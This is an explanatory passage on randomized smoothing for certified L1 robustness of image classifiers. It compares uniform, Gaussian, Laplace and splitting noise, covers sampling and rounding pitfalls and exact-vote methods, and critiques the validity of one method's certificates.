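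*UniCR* (2022) tested noise with densities proportional to e^(−|z/α|^β) on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits that networks recognize so reliably that p is always high. Setting β = 1 gives Laplace noise, β = 2 gives Gaussian noise, and smaller values give heavier tails. The best L1 results came from β = 0.75, which has heavier tails than Laplace noise. This result is a poor guide to choosing noise for CIFAR-10 or ImageNet, because networks are far less certain on those datasets under noise wide enough to certify a useful radius.

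### How well networks cope with each noise

The table compares radii at the same p, but two types of noise with the same σ can produce different values of p. A network may classify inputs more reliably under one type of noise than the other, which could increase the advantage of uniform noise or cancel it.

Yang and colleagues concluded that their improvement from uniform noise comes more from networks being more accurate under it than from the certificate formula. They trained three kinds of network on noisy CIFAR-10 images. A simple fully connected network, whose design doesn't encode how pixels are arranged, was equally accurate under all three types of noise at a given σ. Uniform noise still gave it the highest certified accuracy, but by a smaller margin, which must come from the formula alone. AlexNet, an early convolutional network, was much more accurate under uniform noise than under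 the other two. The gap was larger still for a Wide ResNet, the more modern convolutional network behind their main CIFAR-10 results.

To look for the cause, they applied a fixed rotation of all 3,072 coordinates, which mixes the values of every pixel. Uniform noise kept part of its advantage when they rotated only the images, but lost all of it when they rotated only the noise. The second result makes sense because each coordinate of the rotated noise is a sum of thousands of small independent contributions, and is therefore close to Gaussian whatever the original noise was. The advantage thus depends on each pixel value receiving uniform noise. Yang and colleagues attribute it to an interaction between the noise, the images and convolutional layers, but do not explain how the interaction works.

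Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020), in *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, found no such benefit. They used the same densities as *UniCR*, a family that approaches uniform noise as β grows, and trained a separate convolutional network (ResNet-110) for each shape and noise level. For each network, they measured p on the CIFAR-10 image with the median certified robustness. At a fixed σ, this p was almost the same for every noise shape. They concluded that the variance of the noise determines p and that its shape is largely irrelevant.

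These findings are hard to reconcile. Both groups used convolutional networks on the same dataset and retrained them for each type of noise. Kumar and colleagues report one typical image per network, which could hide differences elsewhere in the test set, while Yang and colleagues compare overall accuracy and find a consistent trend across three architectures. The case for uniform noise does not depend on which finding is right. If the noise's shape has no effect on p, only the radii in the table above matter, and uniform noise still gives the larger radius for every image with p below 0.93.

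Yang and colleagues trained networks on one type of noise and certified them with another at σ = 0.5. Every network was most accurate under the noise it had been trained on, which suggests that training on whichever noise is easiest and certifying with another reduces accuracy.

Uniform noise also has its own weakness when λ is large. Levine and Feizi point out that, once λ exceeds one half, every noisy value between 1 − λ and λ is equally likely whether the original pixel was black, white or anything in between, so it contains no information about the original. These values make up 42 percent of a noisy image at σ = 0.5 and 92 percent at σ = 3.5. The network has to learn to ignore this range, which runs from about −5 to 6 at σ = 3.5, and rely on the values outside it.

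### Why a cube suits L1

Yang and colleagues also asked which noise would be best in theory. When the noise is uniform over a solid shape with a volume of 1, a very small move pushes some of the noisy copies out of the original shape. The fraction pushed out per unit of distance equals the area of the shadow that the shape casts in the direction of the move. An L1 attacker does best by moving along a single coordinate, so a good shape has a small shadow along every coordinate. In high dimensions, the rate is 1 for a cube, about 1.65 for a ball and about 2.72 for an L1 ball, the set of points within a fixed L1 distance of the center. Yang and colleagues proved that no shape of the same volume does better than the cube, using a result about how crystals settle into the shape with the least surface energy for their volume. The proof extends to noise that is not uniform, and shows that the best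 noise for L1 has cubes as its level sets, the surfaces on which the density is constant.

This theorem applies only to images on which the vote is nearly tied, so it does not conflict with Laplace noise's lead at p = 0.99. It also compares densities whose level sets have equal volume rather than densities with equal σ. A ball with the same volume as a cube has a smaller σ, so part of the cube's advantage comes from having more noise. When all three shapes are rescaled to equal σ, the cube's rate is still better than the other two by factors of 1.38 and 2.45, the same factors that separate the uniform radius from the Gaussian and Laplace radii near p = ½.

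Experiments with other cube-shaped noise support the idea that the shape of the level sets matters more than the tails. Yang and colleagues tried densities that fall off exponentially, or as a power, with the largest coordinate of the noise. After tuning, these matched uniform noise on CIFAR-10, while noise with level sets of other shapes did worse.

The exponential version has no outer boundary, so it is a useful test of Lee and colleagues' objection. At equal σ, its radius for a CIFAR-10 image stays within 0.1% of the uniform radius until p reaches 0.9998. Above that, the radius can grow without limit, but doubling it would require 1 − p to be smaller than e^(−3,000), so removing the boundary makes no practical difference to the limit on the radius. This is because the largest coordinate of the noise hardly varies in thousands of dimensions, so nearly all noisy copies lie close to the surface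 of a single cube, as they do with uniform noise.

Yang and colleagues proved that no choice of noise can make the certified radius grow with the size of the image, assuming that the certificate uses only p and that the noise leaves some chance of telling apart two inputs at an L1 distance of 1. In their results, the radii with useful accuracy were about as large on CIFAR-10 as on ImageNet, whose images have 49 times as many values after the usual resizing.

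The cube's advantage is also limited to L1. An L2 attacker can move every coordinate a little, and each move shrinks the overlap. Kumar and colleagues showed that uniform noise can't certify an L2 radius of 2λ/√d or more, where d is the number of coordinates, even if p is 1. For a CIFAR-10 image, this limit is about 0.06σ, while Gaussian noise certifies 1.28σ when p is only 0.9.

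## What sampling costs, and ways to avoid it

The radii compared so far assume that we know p exactly. Estimating it from noisy copies takes time and makes the certified radius smaller. With 100,000 copies per image, Cohen and colleagues needed 15 seconds to certify a CIFAR-10 image and 110 seconds to certify an ImageNet image on one graphics card. They certified only 500 ImageNet images, which would take about 15 hours at that speed. Predicting a class without certifying a radius takes far fewer copies. With 100 copies, a prediction on ImageNet took 0.15 seconds, but the procedure abstained on 12 percent of images. It abstained on 4 percent with 1,000 copies and 1 percent with 10,000.

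### The confidence bound

Suppose 60 percent of the noisy copies receive the winning class. The usual lower bound on p, which Clopper and Pearson published in 1934, is the value of p at which a count this high or higher has a probability of 0.001. The table shows how using this bound affects the uniform radius, 2λ(p − ½).

| Noisy copies | Lower bound on p | Uniform radius | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|
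| 1,000 | 0.551 | 0.10λ | 49% |
| 10,000 | 0.585 | 0.17λ | 15% |
| 100,000 | 0.595 | 0.19λ | 5% |
| No limit | 0.600 | 0.20λ | 0% |

Halving the loss takes about four times as many copies. When the vote is close, all three radii are roughly proportional to p − ½, so Gaussian and Laplace noise lose about the same share of their radius.

When the vote is lopsided, sampling error reduces the three radii by different amounts. If 99 percent of 100,000 noisy copies agree, the other classes' true share could be 1.10 percent rather than 1 percent. The uniform radius depends on the distance between p, the top class's share, and one half, so it falls by only 0.2 percent. The Laplace radius depends on the logarithm of the other classes' share and falls by 2.5 percent. The Gaussian radius falls by 1.6 percent.

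The Clopper-Pearson bound is slightly too cautious because vote counts are whole numbers. In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) recommends a version that uses one extra random number to make the failure probability exactly 0.001. This improves the bound by less than one additional vote would, so the difference is noticeable only when almost every copy agrees.

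### When every vote agrees

Even a unanimous vote does not prove that p is 1. If the true probability is p, then n copies all agree with probability pⁿ. The lower bound is the value at which this equals 0.001, which is 0.001^(1/n), or 0.99993 for 100,000 copies. No image can have a larger certified radius than this value of p allows:

| Noisy copies | Uniform | Gaussian | Laplace |
|---|---|---|---|
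| 1,000 | 1.71σ | 2.46σ | 3.03σ |
| 10,000 | 1.73σ | 3.20σ | 4.66σ |
| 100,000 | 1.73σ | 3.81σ | 6.28σ |
| 1,000,000 | 1.73σ | 4.35σ | 7.91σ |

Sampling barely lowers the largest radius that uniform noise can certify, since that radius can never exceed λ, or 1.73σ. With Gaussian and Laplace noise, only the number of noisy copies sampled limits the largest radius. Each tenfold increase in copies raises the Laplace limit by 1.63σ, but raises the Gaussian limit by less each time. Certifying a radius of 5σ takes about 16,000 unanimous votes with Laplace noise and 24 million with Gaussian noise.

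In many published graphs, certified accuracy declines gradually as the radius increases and then suddenly drops to zero, because all the images still certified reach the ceiling at the same radius.

### When the winner has less than half the vote

A different loss comes from the usual assumption that a single rival holds all of the remaining 1 − p. If three classes have 45, 30 and 25 percent of the vote, this assumption gives no certificate, however many copies we draw. With exact vote shares, using the gap between the top two classes gives a certified radius of 0.15λ, or 0.26σ, under uniform noise. The two-class Gaussian formula gives 0.20σ. Knowing the runner-up's share p₂ adds λ(1 − p − p₂) to the uniform-noise formula, where 1 − p − p₂ is the combined share of all the lower-ranked classes.

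With sampled votes, we need a lower bound on the winner's probability and an upper bound on the strongest rival's. *Regularized Training and Tight Certification for Randomized Smoothed Classifier with Provable Robustness* (Feng, Wu and colleagues, 2020) divides the allowed failure probability between these two bounds. If each gets 0.0005, 100,000 copies give a certified radius of 0.14λ in the example, close to the exact value. With 1,000 copies, the radius falls to about 0.05λ.

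But we don't know for certain which rival is strongest. *Integrating uncertainty quantification into randomized smoothing based robustness guarantees* (2024) uses a statistical test to identify the runner-up, and goes back to 1 − p if the test is inconclusive. In the example, a first sample of 100 copies would be too small to tell the 30 percent class from the 25 percent class, so this method would probably certify nothing.

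Delattre, Caillon and colleagues (2025), in *Bridging the Theoretical Gap in Randomized Smoothing*, instead compute a confidence interval for every class and divide the failure probability by the number of classes. For ImageNet, each interval gets a failure probability of one millionth. This still certifies about 0.136λ in the example with 100,000 copies, but almost nothing with 1,000. To reduce the loss, they use a first sample to sort the classes into the likely winner, the likely runner-up and a group of all the others. If the group gets more votes than the runner-up, they take classes out of it and treat them separately. They then divide the failure probability by the number of groups instead of the number of classes.

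Dividing the failure probability by two, as Voráček did, is enough for any number of classes if a separate first sample has already chosen the winning class. The certificate then depends on only two intervals, the winner's and that of its true strongest rival. We can use the highest upper bound among all the rivals, since it is at least as high as the strongest rival's own bound. Delattre and colleagues argue that dividing by two is a mistake, which it is if every interval has to be correct at once.

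### Rounding errors can make a certificate false

The confidence bounds also assume that the noisy copies follow the distribution used in the proof. Computers round the result whenever they add noise to a pixel value. *Sound Randomized Smoothing in Floating-Point Arithmetic* (Voráček and Hein, 2023) showed that a classifier can use this rounding to identify which input a noisy copy came from.

They illustrate the problem with a very coarse number format, in which numbers between 4 and 8 are 0.25 apart and numbers between 2 and 4 are 0.125 apart. Subtracting 4.25 from 6.5 gives 2.25, and subtracting 4.5 gives 2. The format has no number between 4.25 and 4.5, so noise cannot turn 6.5 into 2.125, although it can easily turn 2 into 2.125. A classifier that receives 2.125 can therefore rule out 6.5 as the original input. This violates the proof's assumption that nearby inputs produce mostly the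 same noisy values.

Ordinary 32-bit numbers are much finer but have the same weakness. Voráček and Hein built a base classifier that takes a single number as input. It subtracts 210/255, adds 210/255 back, and returns class 1 if the result exactly equals the input. Noisy copies of 210/255 practically always pass this test, while copies of 0 pass only 46 percent of the time. The smoothed classifier therefore returns class 1 at 210/255 and class 0 at 0. With σ = 0.5 and 100,000 copies, the standard procedure certified a radius of 1.26 around 210/255, even though 0 is only 0.82 away and gets a different class. That radius comes from a simple confidence bound, and the Clopper-Pearson bound gives an even larger false radius of 1.9. L1 and L2 distances are the same for single numbers, so the certificate is false in both norms.

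The same trick works on images. Applying the test to all 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 1 gave a certified radius of 3.81. Raising 512 randomly chosen values by one brightness step reduced the class's vote to roughly 20 percent. That change has an L2 size of 0.09 and an L1 size of 2.0, both well inside the radius.

These classifiers are designed to be malicious, and Voráček and Hein found no substantial errors in the certificates of the ordinary networks they tested. They worry that a company could fake certificates for a test set it knows in advance. The experiments used Gaussian noise, but adding Laplace or uniform noise also causes rounding. In 2012, Ilya Mironov used rounding in Laplace noise to break differential privacy guarantees.

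Their repair works for quantized data, such as ordinary image files. It rounds every noisy value to the pixel grid, extended beyond black and white, before the network receives it. The certificate holds for any base classifier, so the rounding can count as part of the classifier without affecting the proof. Each noisy value then has a limited number of possible results, whose probabilities the program can calculate to any desired precision. To sample the noise, the program draws a random 64-bit integer and looks up the corresponding amount in a table. The pixel and the noise are both whole numbers of grid steps, so adding them causes no rounding error. Replacing the table would adapt the method to uniform or Laplace noise.

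After the repair, the procedure certified a radius of 0.6 in the one-number example, below 0.82. For ordinary networks on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, certified accuracy stayed within one percentage point of the standard method. Certifying a CIFAR-10 image took 9.87 seconds instead of 9.82 when the program reused the same 100,000 noise samples for every image, and 31.7 seconds when it drew new noise for each image. Reusing samples means errors on different images are no longer independent, but the failure probability for each image is still 0.001.

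Data that do not lie on a grid are harder to handle. One option is to round the input first and subtract the rounding distance from the radius. For 3,072 coordinates and a grid spacing of 0.001, this reduces the radius by at most 0.03 in L2 but by up to 1.54 in L1, because L1 adds up the changes in all the coordinates. The other option is to calculate a separate table for each input value, which is slow but keeps the full radius.

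### Exact votes for decision stumps

Sampling is unnecessary if we can calculate the vote exactly. Splitting noise has few enough outcomes that we can evaluate a neural network on all of them. Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2022), in *(De-)Randomized Smoothing for Decision Stump Ensembles*, keep ordinary noise and use a simpler model, an ensemble of decision stumps. Each stump checks whether one feature of the input is above a threshold and returns one of two scores between 0 and 1. The ensemble averages these scores and chooses between two classes according to whether the average is above one half.

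The method first combines all stumps that use the same feature. Their total score depends only on that feature and is constant between thresholds, so the probability of each possible score is the probability that the noisy feature falls in a given interval. For uniform or Gaussian noise, a standard formula gives this probability exactly. The noise is independent across features, so the scores from different features are also independent.

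The algorithm then adds the features one at a time and keeps track of the probability of every possible total. If feature i contributes a score s with probability pᵢ(s), the probability of a total t is

Pᵢ(t) = Σ Pᵢ₋₁(t − s) · pᵢ(s), summed over all scores s that feature i can contribute.

For example, take three features with values 0.8, 0.6 and 0.4 and uniform noise with λ = 1. Each feature has one stump that scores 1 above zero and 0 below it. The noisy features are above zero with probabilities 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7.

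| Total score | After one feature | After two | After three |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.006 |
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.26 | 0.092 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.72 | 0.398 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 0.504 |

The 0.26 in the third column is 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2, since a total of 1 can come from either feature. The average is above one half when the total is 2 or 3, so p is exactly 0.902 and the certified L1 radius is 0.80. This ensemble is more robust than the certified radius indicates, because an attacker would need a total change of about 1.7 to alter its answer.

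With arbitrary scores, the number of possible totals would grow exponentially with the number of features. Horváth and colleagues prevent this by rounding each stump's scores to a grid, typically with 100 steps, when they build the model. The calculation is then exact for the rounded model. It never creates noisy inputs, so the classifier's output cannot depend on how noise is rounded, as it does in Voráček and Hein's examples.

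Exact probabilities also help with training. Once a stump's threshold is fixed, the best score on each side is the share of the training data there that belongs to class 1, with each example weighted by its probability of landing on that side under noise. On a breast cancer dataset with Gaussian noise, training this way gave a certified accuracy of 86.1 percent at an L2 radius of 0.5, compared with 75.2 percent for training on randomly drawn noisy copies and 25.5 percent for training on clean data.

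The table shows the L1 results with uniform noise. The earlier method by Wang and colleagues certifies stump ensembles without smoothing by bounding how much an attacker can change their scores. Boosting adds stumps or whole ensembles that focus on examples the current model cannot yet certify.

| Dataset | L1 radius | Wang and colleagues | Exact smoothing | Exact smoothing with boosting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
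| Breast cancer | 1.0 | 64.2% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| Diabetes | 0.05 | 68.2% | 69.5% | 72.1% |
| Pictures of shoes | 0.5 | 67.8% | 83.3% | 84.2% |
| Handwritten 1 or 5 | 1.0 | 83.8% | 94.1% | 98.1% |
| Handwritten 2 or 6 | 1.0 | 66.5% | 93.9% | 94.1% |

With wider noise, certified accuracy for telling a handwritten 1 from a 5 was still 87.3 percent at a radius of 4.0. At these noise levels, the best thresholds lay outside the range of the original pixel values, because the middle of the noisy range is uninformative.

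Horváth and colleagues compared exact calculation with sampling on the same task, using Gaussian noise and L2 changes. Exact calculation took less than a thousandth of a second per image and increased the average certified radius by 33.1 percent over sampling with 100,000 copies. Most of this gain comes from removing the limit that sampling places on Gaussian radii. The gain would be much smaller with uniform noise, because sampling barely lowers its maximum certified radius.

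The method can also handle features without a natural distance, such as a person's occupation. It assumes that an attacker can replace a fixed number of them, calculates the largest effect this could have on the total score, and shifts the distribution of totals by that amount before computing p. But it does not work for neural networks or for arbitrary ensembles of larger decision trees. The tasks in the table all have two classes and are much easier than CIFAR-10, so the high accuracies are weak evidence of what exact votes could achieve on CIFAR-10.

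### Laplace-Bridged Smoothing

*Laplace-Bridged Randomized Smoothing for Fast Certified Robustness* (Lin, Mazumder and colleagues, 2026) reports much higher L1 accuracies for neural networks on CIFAR-10, including 81.0 percent at radius 3.0 using the certificate for uniform noise. The method avoids running the network on noisy copies and does not require training with noise. It is named after the Laplace bridge, an approximation that replaces one probability distribution with another, and has no special connection to Laplace noise.

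The method runs the network once on the clean image x. It also calculates the Jacobian J, a matrix that describes how small changes to the pixels affect the features φ(x) that enter the network's last layer. It then assumes that noise ε changes these features in a straight line:

φ(x + ε) ≈ φ(x) + Jε.

If W is the weight matrix of the last layer, the network's raw class scores are Wφ(x) plus a random term WJε. The method treats these scores as Gaussian, with mean μ = Wφ(x) and a covariance matrix Σ that it calculates from J and the noise variance. It also adds uncertainty about the last layer's weights, although the real network's weights are fixed.

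The Laplace bridge converts this Gaussian into a Dirichlet distribution, which generates random sets of class probabilities that add up to 1. For K classes, the parameter for class k is

aₖ = (1/Σₖₖ) · (1 − 2/K + (e^(μₖ)/K²) · Σⱼ e^(−μⱼ)),

where Σₖₖ is the variance of class k's score and the last sum runs over all classes. The method draws 100,000 sets of probabilities from this distribution and counts how often the predicted class has the highest one. It computes a Clopper-Pearson bound from the count and puts it into the usual radius formula. On a data-center graphics card, this took 0.7 seconds for a CIFAR-10 image, compared with 9.8 seconds for ordinary sampling. The speedup reached 494 times on a Raspberry Pi, a small low-cost computer.

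The confidence bound is valid only for the Dirichlet distribution. It accounts for the error from drawing 100,000 samples instead of infinitely many, but not for the difference between the Dirichlet distribution and the network's real outputs under noise. A certificate for the smoothed classifier needs a lower bound on the real network's p. To get one, Lin and colleagues would have to bound the total error of their approximations and subtract it from the confidence bound.

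The paper's main theorem covers only the last approximation. It bounds the difference between the Gaussian model and the Dirichlet distribution when Σ is small, but the paper doesn't calculate the constant in the bound or subtract the error. The proof chooses the Dirichlet parameters by matching the mean and covariance, while the algorithm uses the formula above. No theorem bounds the error from treating the network as linear. That error could be large, because the linear approximation is meant for small changes, and Gaussian noise with σ = 0.5 moves a CIFAR-10 image by an L2 distance of about 28.

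Even an exact vote count for the linear model would not give a certificate. The proof of randomized smoothing requires the same base classifier at x and at an altered input x′. Laplace-Bridged Smoothing builds a new linear model at x′, with a different Jacobian, so the vote at x does not bound the vote at x′.

The approximation uses only the variance of the noise, so Laplace, uniform and Gaussian noise with the same σ produce the same estimated vote, even if the real network responds to them differently. Lin and colleagues say that their theory covers Gaussian noise and L2 changes, and that extending it to other noise is future work.

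Their own results show that the approximation fails badly for these networks. The table gives certified L1 accuracy on CIFAR-10 with uniform noise.

| Method | Radius 0.5 | Radius 1.0 | Radius 2.0 | Radius 3.0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct sampling, network trained without noise | 10.2% | 10.4% | 10.6% | 9.1% |
| Direct sampling, network trained with noise | 69.8% | 59.4% | 43.7% | 29.2% |
| Laplace-Bridged Smoothing, network trained without noise | 86.1% | 85.0% | 82.7% | 81.0% |

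Direct sampling estimates p from the network's actual predictions. For networks trained without noise, it certifies about 10 percent of images, the same as for a classifier that always predicts the same one of the ten classes. If the bounds from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing were valid for the same networks and noise, direct sampling would give values of p at least as high and certify nearly as many images.

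The L1 comparison gives no noise levels, but the L2 comparison uses σ = 0.5 for every method. At radius zero, for networks trained without noise, direct sampling certifies 8.4 percent of CIFAR-10 images, while Laplace-Bridged Smoothing reports 85.4 percent. For at least 77 percent of the images, the new method puts p above one half but 100,000 real votes do not confirm it. Sampling error cannot explain this, because with that many copies the bound is usually within about half a percentage point of the true p.

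Training with noise makes the disagreement clearer. It raises the result from direct sampling at radius zero from 8.4 to 63.4 percent, but slightly lowers the accuracy from Laplace-Bridged Smoothing. Direct sampling shows that the Laplace-Bridged Smoothing results without noise training are far too high, whereas Lin and colleagues attribute the drop to the approximation being less accurate for networks trained with noise. The 81 percent figure is therefore not a certified accuracy for the smoothed classifier, and it should not be ranked with results from uniform noise or splitting noise.

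## Splitting noise and how it removes the randomness

We can compute a neural network's vote exactly only if the noise has few enough possible outcomes to try them all. Levine and Feizi (2021) designed such noise for L1 changes in *Improved, Deterministic Smoothing for L1 Certified Robustness*. Other exact methods limit the base classifier to a simple type, as Horváth and colleagues did with decision stumps, or take time that grows exponentially with the number of coordinates. Levine and Feizi's method accepts any base classifier and runs it between a hundred and a few thousand times per image, depending on the noise level.

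### A random cut for each pixel value

Splitting noise (SSN) adds nothing to the image. For each pixel value xᵢ, it draws a random cut sᵢ that is equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 2λ. Suppose for now that λ is at least ½, so that the cut can fall anywhere in the range of pixel values. A cut below 1 splits this range into two pieces, one from 0 to sᵢ and one from sᵢ to 1, and SSN replaces xᵢ by the midpoint of the piece that contains it. A cut above 1 misses the range, which stays in one piece, and the noisy value is ½ whatever xᵢ was. As a formula, the noisy value is

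x̃ᵢ = (min(sᵢ, 1) + 1[xᵢ > sᵢ]) / 2,

where 1[xᵢ > sᵢ] equals 1 if xᵢ is greater than sᵢ and 0 otherwise.

With λ = 1.5, for example, the cut lies between 0 and 3. A cut at 0.6 turns a pixel value of 0.2 into 0.3 and 0.9 into 0.8. A cut at 2.4 turns both values into 0.5.

A noisy value other than ½ gives the base classifier only the position of the random cut and whether the original pixel value was above it. For example, a noisy value of 0.3 arises only when the cut is at 0.6 and the pixel value is at most 0.6, while 0.8 arises only when the cut is at 0.6 and the pixel value is above 0.6.

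When λ is less than ½, which corresponds to σ below 0.29, a single cut between 0 and 2λ would leave the upper part of the range untouched. SSN then repeats the cut at sᵢ + 2λ, sᵢ + 4λ and so on up to 1. The piece that contains xᵢ runs from

max(2λ⌈(xᵢ − sᵢ)/2λ − 1⌉ + sᵢ, 0) to min(2λ⌈(xᵢ − sᵢ)/2λ⌉ + sᵢ, 1),

where ⌈ ⌉ means rounding up to a whole number. The noisy value is again the midpoint. With λ = 0.2 and a first cut at 0.3, the second cut is at 0.7. A pixel value of 0.2 becomes 0.15, 0.6 becomes 0.5, and 0.9 becomes 0.85. The same formula covers larger λ, since the repeated cuts then fall outside the range.

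### Proof of the guarantee

Let x be an image and x′ an altered version in which the i-th value has changed by δᵢ. When both are given the same cuts, the noisy values x̃ᵢ and x̃′ᵢ can differ only if a cut falls in the gap between xᵢ and x′ᵢ, which has length |δᵢ|. The cuts are 2λ apart, and their position is uniformly random over a length of 2λ. If the gap is shorter than 2λ, at most one cut can fall in it, and this happens with probability |δᵢ|/2λ. If the total change is 2λ or more, the bound below holds trivially.

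The two noisy images differ if at least one of their values does. The probability of this is at most the sum of the separate probabilities, a rule known as the union bound:

P(x̃ ≠ x̃′) ≤ Σ|δᵢ|/2λ = ‖δ‖₁/2λ.

Whenever the noisy versions of x and x′ are the same, the base classifier gives them the same class, so no class's share of the vote can differ between x and x′ by more than ‖δ‖₁/2λ. Uniform noise has the same bound, so as with uniform noise, the certified radius is 2λ(p − ½) if we know only p, and λ(p − p₂) if we also know the runner-up's share p₂.

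This proof doesn't assume that the cuts for different pixel values are independent, unlike the proof for uniform noise, which multiplied probabilities to find the volume of a box. Suppose an attacker changes two values, each by enough that a cut separates the old value from the new one 10 percent of the time. The noisy image then changes 19 percent of the time if the cuts are independent, 10 percent if both noisy values always change together, and 20 percent if they never do. The union bound of 20 percent covers all three cases. We can therefore link the cuts in any way, as long as each one is still uniform on its own.

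### A pixel with five levels

For quantized data with q steps, Levine and Feizi place the cuts halfway between adjacent pixel levels, so no pixel value lies on a cut. They also round 2λ down to a multiple of 1/q. Each pixel value then has 2λq possible cuts, all equally likely.

With q = 4 and 2λ = 5/4, the possible pixel values are 0, ¼, ½, ¾ and 1, and there are five possible cuts. The table shows what each cut does to a pixel value before and after an attacker raises it from ¼ to ½.

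| Cut | Noisy value from ¼ | Noisy value from ½ |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 9/16 | 9/16 |
| 3/8 | 3/16 | 11/16 |
| 5/8 | 5/16 | 5/16 |
| 7/8 | 7/16 | 7/16 |
| 9/8 | 1/2 | 1/2 |

Only the cut at 3/8 separates the two levels, so one in five noisy values changes. This matches the formula |δᵢ|/2λ = (1/4)/(5/4) = 1/5.

### One random number for the whole image

If every pixel value had its own independent cut, an exact vote would have to cover (2λq)ᵈ combinations, where d is the number of values in the image. For a CIFAR-10 image at σ = 0.5, the number of combinations has 8,124 digits.

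Deterministic splitting noise (DSSN) avoids this by drawing only one random number, s_base, for the whole image. Each pixel value also has a fixed offset vᵢ, a multiple of 1/q chosen before training. The cut for that value is

sᵢ = (s_base + vᵢ) mod 2λ,

where "mod 2λ" means that a cut beyond 2λ wraps around to the start of the range. As s_base runs through its possible values, every sᵢ runs through all the possible cuts once, in an order that depends on its offset. Each cut is therefore uniform, as the proof requires.

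Here is the whole procedure for a three-value image (¼, ½, ¾), with the same q and λ as before and offsets of 0, ½ and 1.

| s_base | Cuts | Noisy image |
|---|---|---|
| 1/8 | 1/8, 5/8, 9/8 | 9/16, 5/16, 1/2 |
| 3/8 | 3/8, 7/8, 1/8 | 3/16, 7/16, 9/16 |
| 5/8 | 5/8, 9/8, 3/8 | 5/16, 1/2, 11/16 |
| 7/8 | 7/8, 1/8, 5/8 | 7/16, 9/16, 13/16 |
| 9/8 | 9/8, 3/8, 7/8 | 1/2, 11/16, 7/16 |

DSSN runs the base classifier on these five noisy images and counts the votes. Independent cuts would have required 125. Adding more pixels to the image adds columns to the list but no rows, so the number of evaluations is 2λq for an image of any size. For ordinary images with 256 levels, it depends only on the noise level:

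| σ | 2λ after rounding | Evaluations | Share of values replaced by ½ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 0.52 | 132 | – |
| 0.5 | 1.73 | 441 | 42% |
| 1.0 | 3.46 | 883 | 71% |
| 2.0 | 6.93 | 1,766 | 86% |
| 3.5 | 12.12 | 3,091 | 92% |

Even the largest of these numbers is about a thirtieth of the 100,000 random copies that sampling usually takes.

With exact votes, the certificate can be computed by counting. Changing one pixel value by one step of 1/255 moves it past one possible cut, so exactly one of the noisy images changes and at most one vote moves. Suppose that σ = 0.5 and that the winner has 300 of the 441 votes and the runner-up 100. In the worst case, each step moves one vote from the winner to the runner-up. They can't tie in fewer than 100 steps, so the certified radius is 100/255, or 0.39. The one-half rule would give only 0.31, because it counts all 141 remaining votes as the runner-up's.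 Levine and Feizi break ties in favor of the class that comes first in a fixed order, which allows the guarantee to include the case where a change leads to an exact tie.

The guarantee has no failure probability, and the procedure never abstains. The guarantee also covers the classifier that people would run, rather than an ideal version of it. However, an exact prediction takes as many evaluations as a certificate, whereas a system that samples can make a quick prediction from 100 copies when nobody needs a certified radius.

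DSSN also avoids the rounding problem that Voráček and Hein found in programs that add noise to pixel values. When λ is at least ½, the program computes the noisy value only from the cut and which side of it the pixel value is on. Two pixel values on the same side therefore produce exactly the same number, so rounding errors cannot reveal which one was the input.

### Why pixels need different offsets

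Giving every pixel value the same cut would be simpler and the certificate would still be valid, but the classifier would be nearly useless at high noise levels. Whenever the shared cut landed above 1, every value in the noisy image would be ½, leaving the base classifier with a uniform gray image and no information about the original.

At σ = 0.5, this would happen in 186 of the 441 evaluations. The class that the base classifier assigns to the gray image would therefore get at least 186 votes for every input. Any other class could get at most the remaining 255 votes, a lead of 69, so the certified radius for an image assigned to that class could not exceed 0.14. Once λ is above 1, or σ above about 0.58, the gray image accounts for more than half of the evaluations, and the smoothed classifier would give the same answer for every input.

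With varied offsets, the values of ½ are spread across all the noisy images. At σ = 3.5, each noisy CIFAR-10 image has on average about 253 informative values out of 3,072, and their positions differ from image to image.

Levine and Feizi choose the offsets with a pseudorandom number generator. When they repeated their CIFAR-10 experiments with two other sets of offsets, retraining the networks each time, the best certified accuracies at each radius stayed within 0.65 percentage points of each other. The proof allows an arbitrary ordering of the cuts for each pixel value, instead of one fixed order with different starting points. But a program would have to store 465 million numbers to represent those orderings for an ImageNet image at σ = 3.5. Levine and Feizi (2022), in *Provable Adversarial Robustness for Fractional Lp Threat Models*, tested arbitrary orderings on CIFAR-10 for a method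 that builds on DSSN and found no practical benefit.

### Why uniform noise cannot share a random number

For a single pixel value and λ = ½, splitting noise and uniform noise are almost the same thing. If ε is uniform between −½ and ½, then the noisy value under splitting noise has the same distribution as

(x + ε)/2 + ¼,

which is just a rescaled version of the value under uniform noise. It might therefore seem that we could also add the same random number to every pixel value, try all its possible values, and get an exact certificate from uniform noise. Levine and Feizi give a counterexample with two pixel values.

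Let the base classifier return class A if the first noisy value exceeds the second by more than 0.4, and class B otherwise. The original image is (0.8, 0.2) and the altered image is (0.6, 0.4), so the L1 distance between them is 0.4. If the noise adds the same number to both values, their difference stays at 0.6 for the original image and 0.2 for the altered one. Class A therefore gets every vote at the original image and none at the altered image. But with p = 1 and λ = ½, the formula 2λ(p − ½) certifies a radius of 0.5, which includes the altered image, so the certificate is false.

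The error can be arbitrarily large. If the classifier's threshold were 0.59 instead of 0.4, an L1 change of 0.01 could switch all the votes.

With one shared cut, the noisy versions of the same two images are identical if the cut is below 0.2, between 0.4 and 0.6, or above 0.8. A cut between 0.2 and 0.4 separates the second value from its altered version, and a cut between 0.6 and 0.8 does the same for the first value. The noisy images therefore differ 40 percent of the time, which equals the union bound, so no base classifier could change its vote by more than that.

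Added noise and splitting noise behave differently because anyone who knows the number added to a pixel value can subtract it and recover the original, while knowing a cut reveals only which side of it the value was on. If the same noise is added to every pixel, the classifier can compare pixels and remove the noise completely. Independent noise prevents this because the noise on one value can't be inferred from the others. Levine and Feizi prove that, at λ = ½, the two methods produce equivalent noisy images only when the noise on every value is independent.

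### Uninformative values

Splitting noise has another advantage over uniform noise, which does not depend on removing the randomness. When λ is above ½, uniform noise produces values between 1 − λ and λ with probability (2λ − 1)/(2λ), and these values contain no information about the original. Under splitting noise, a cut misses the range of pixel values with the same probability, and the noisy value is then always ½.

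Levine and Feizi give a rule that converts a noisy value z under uniform noise into the matching value under splitting noise:

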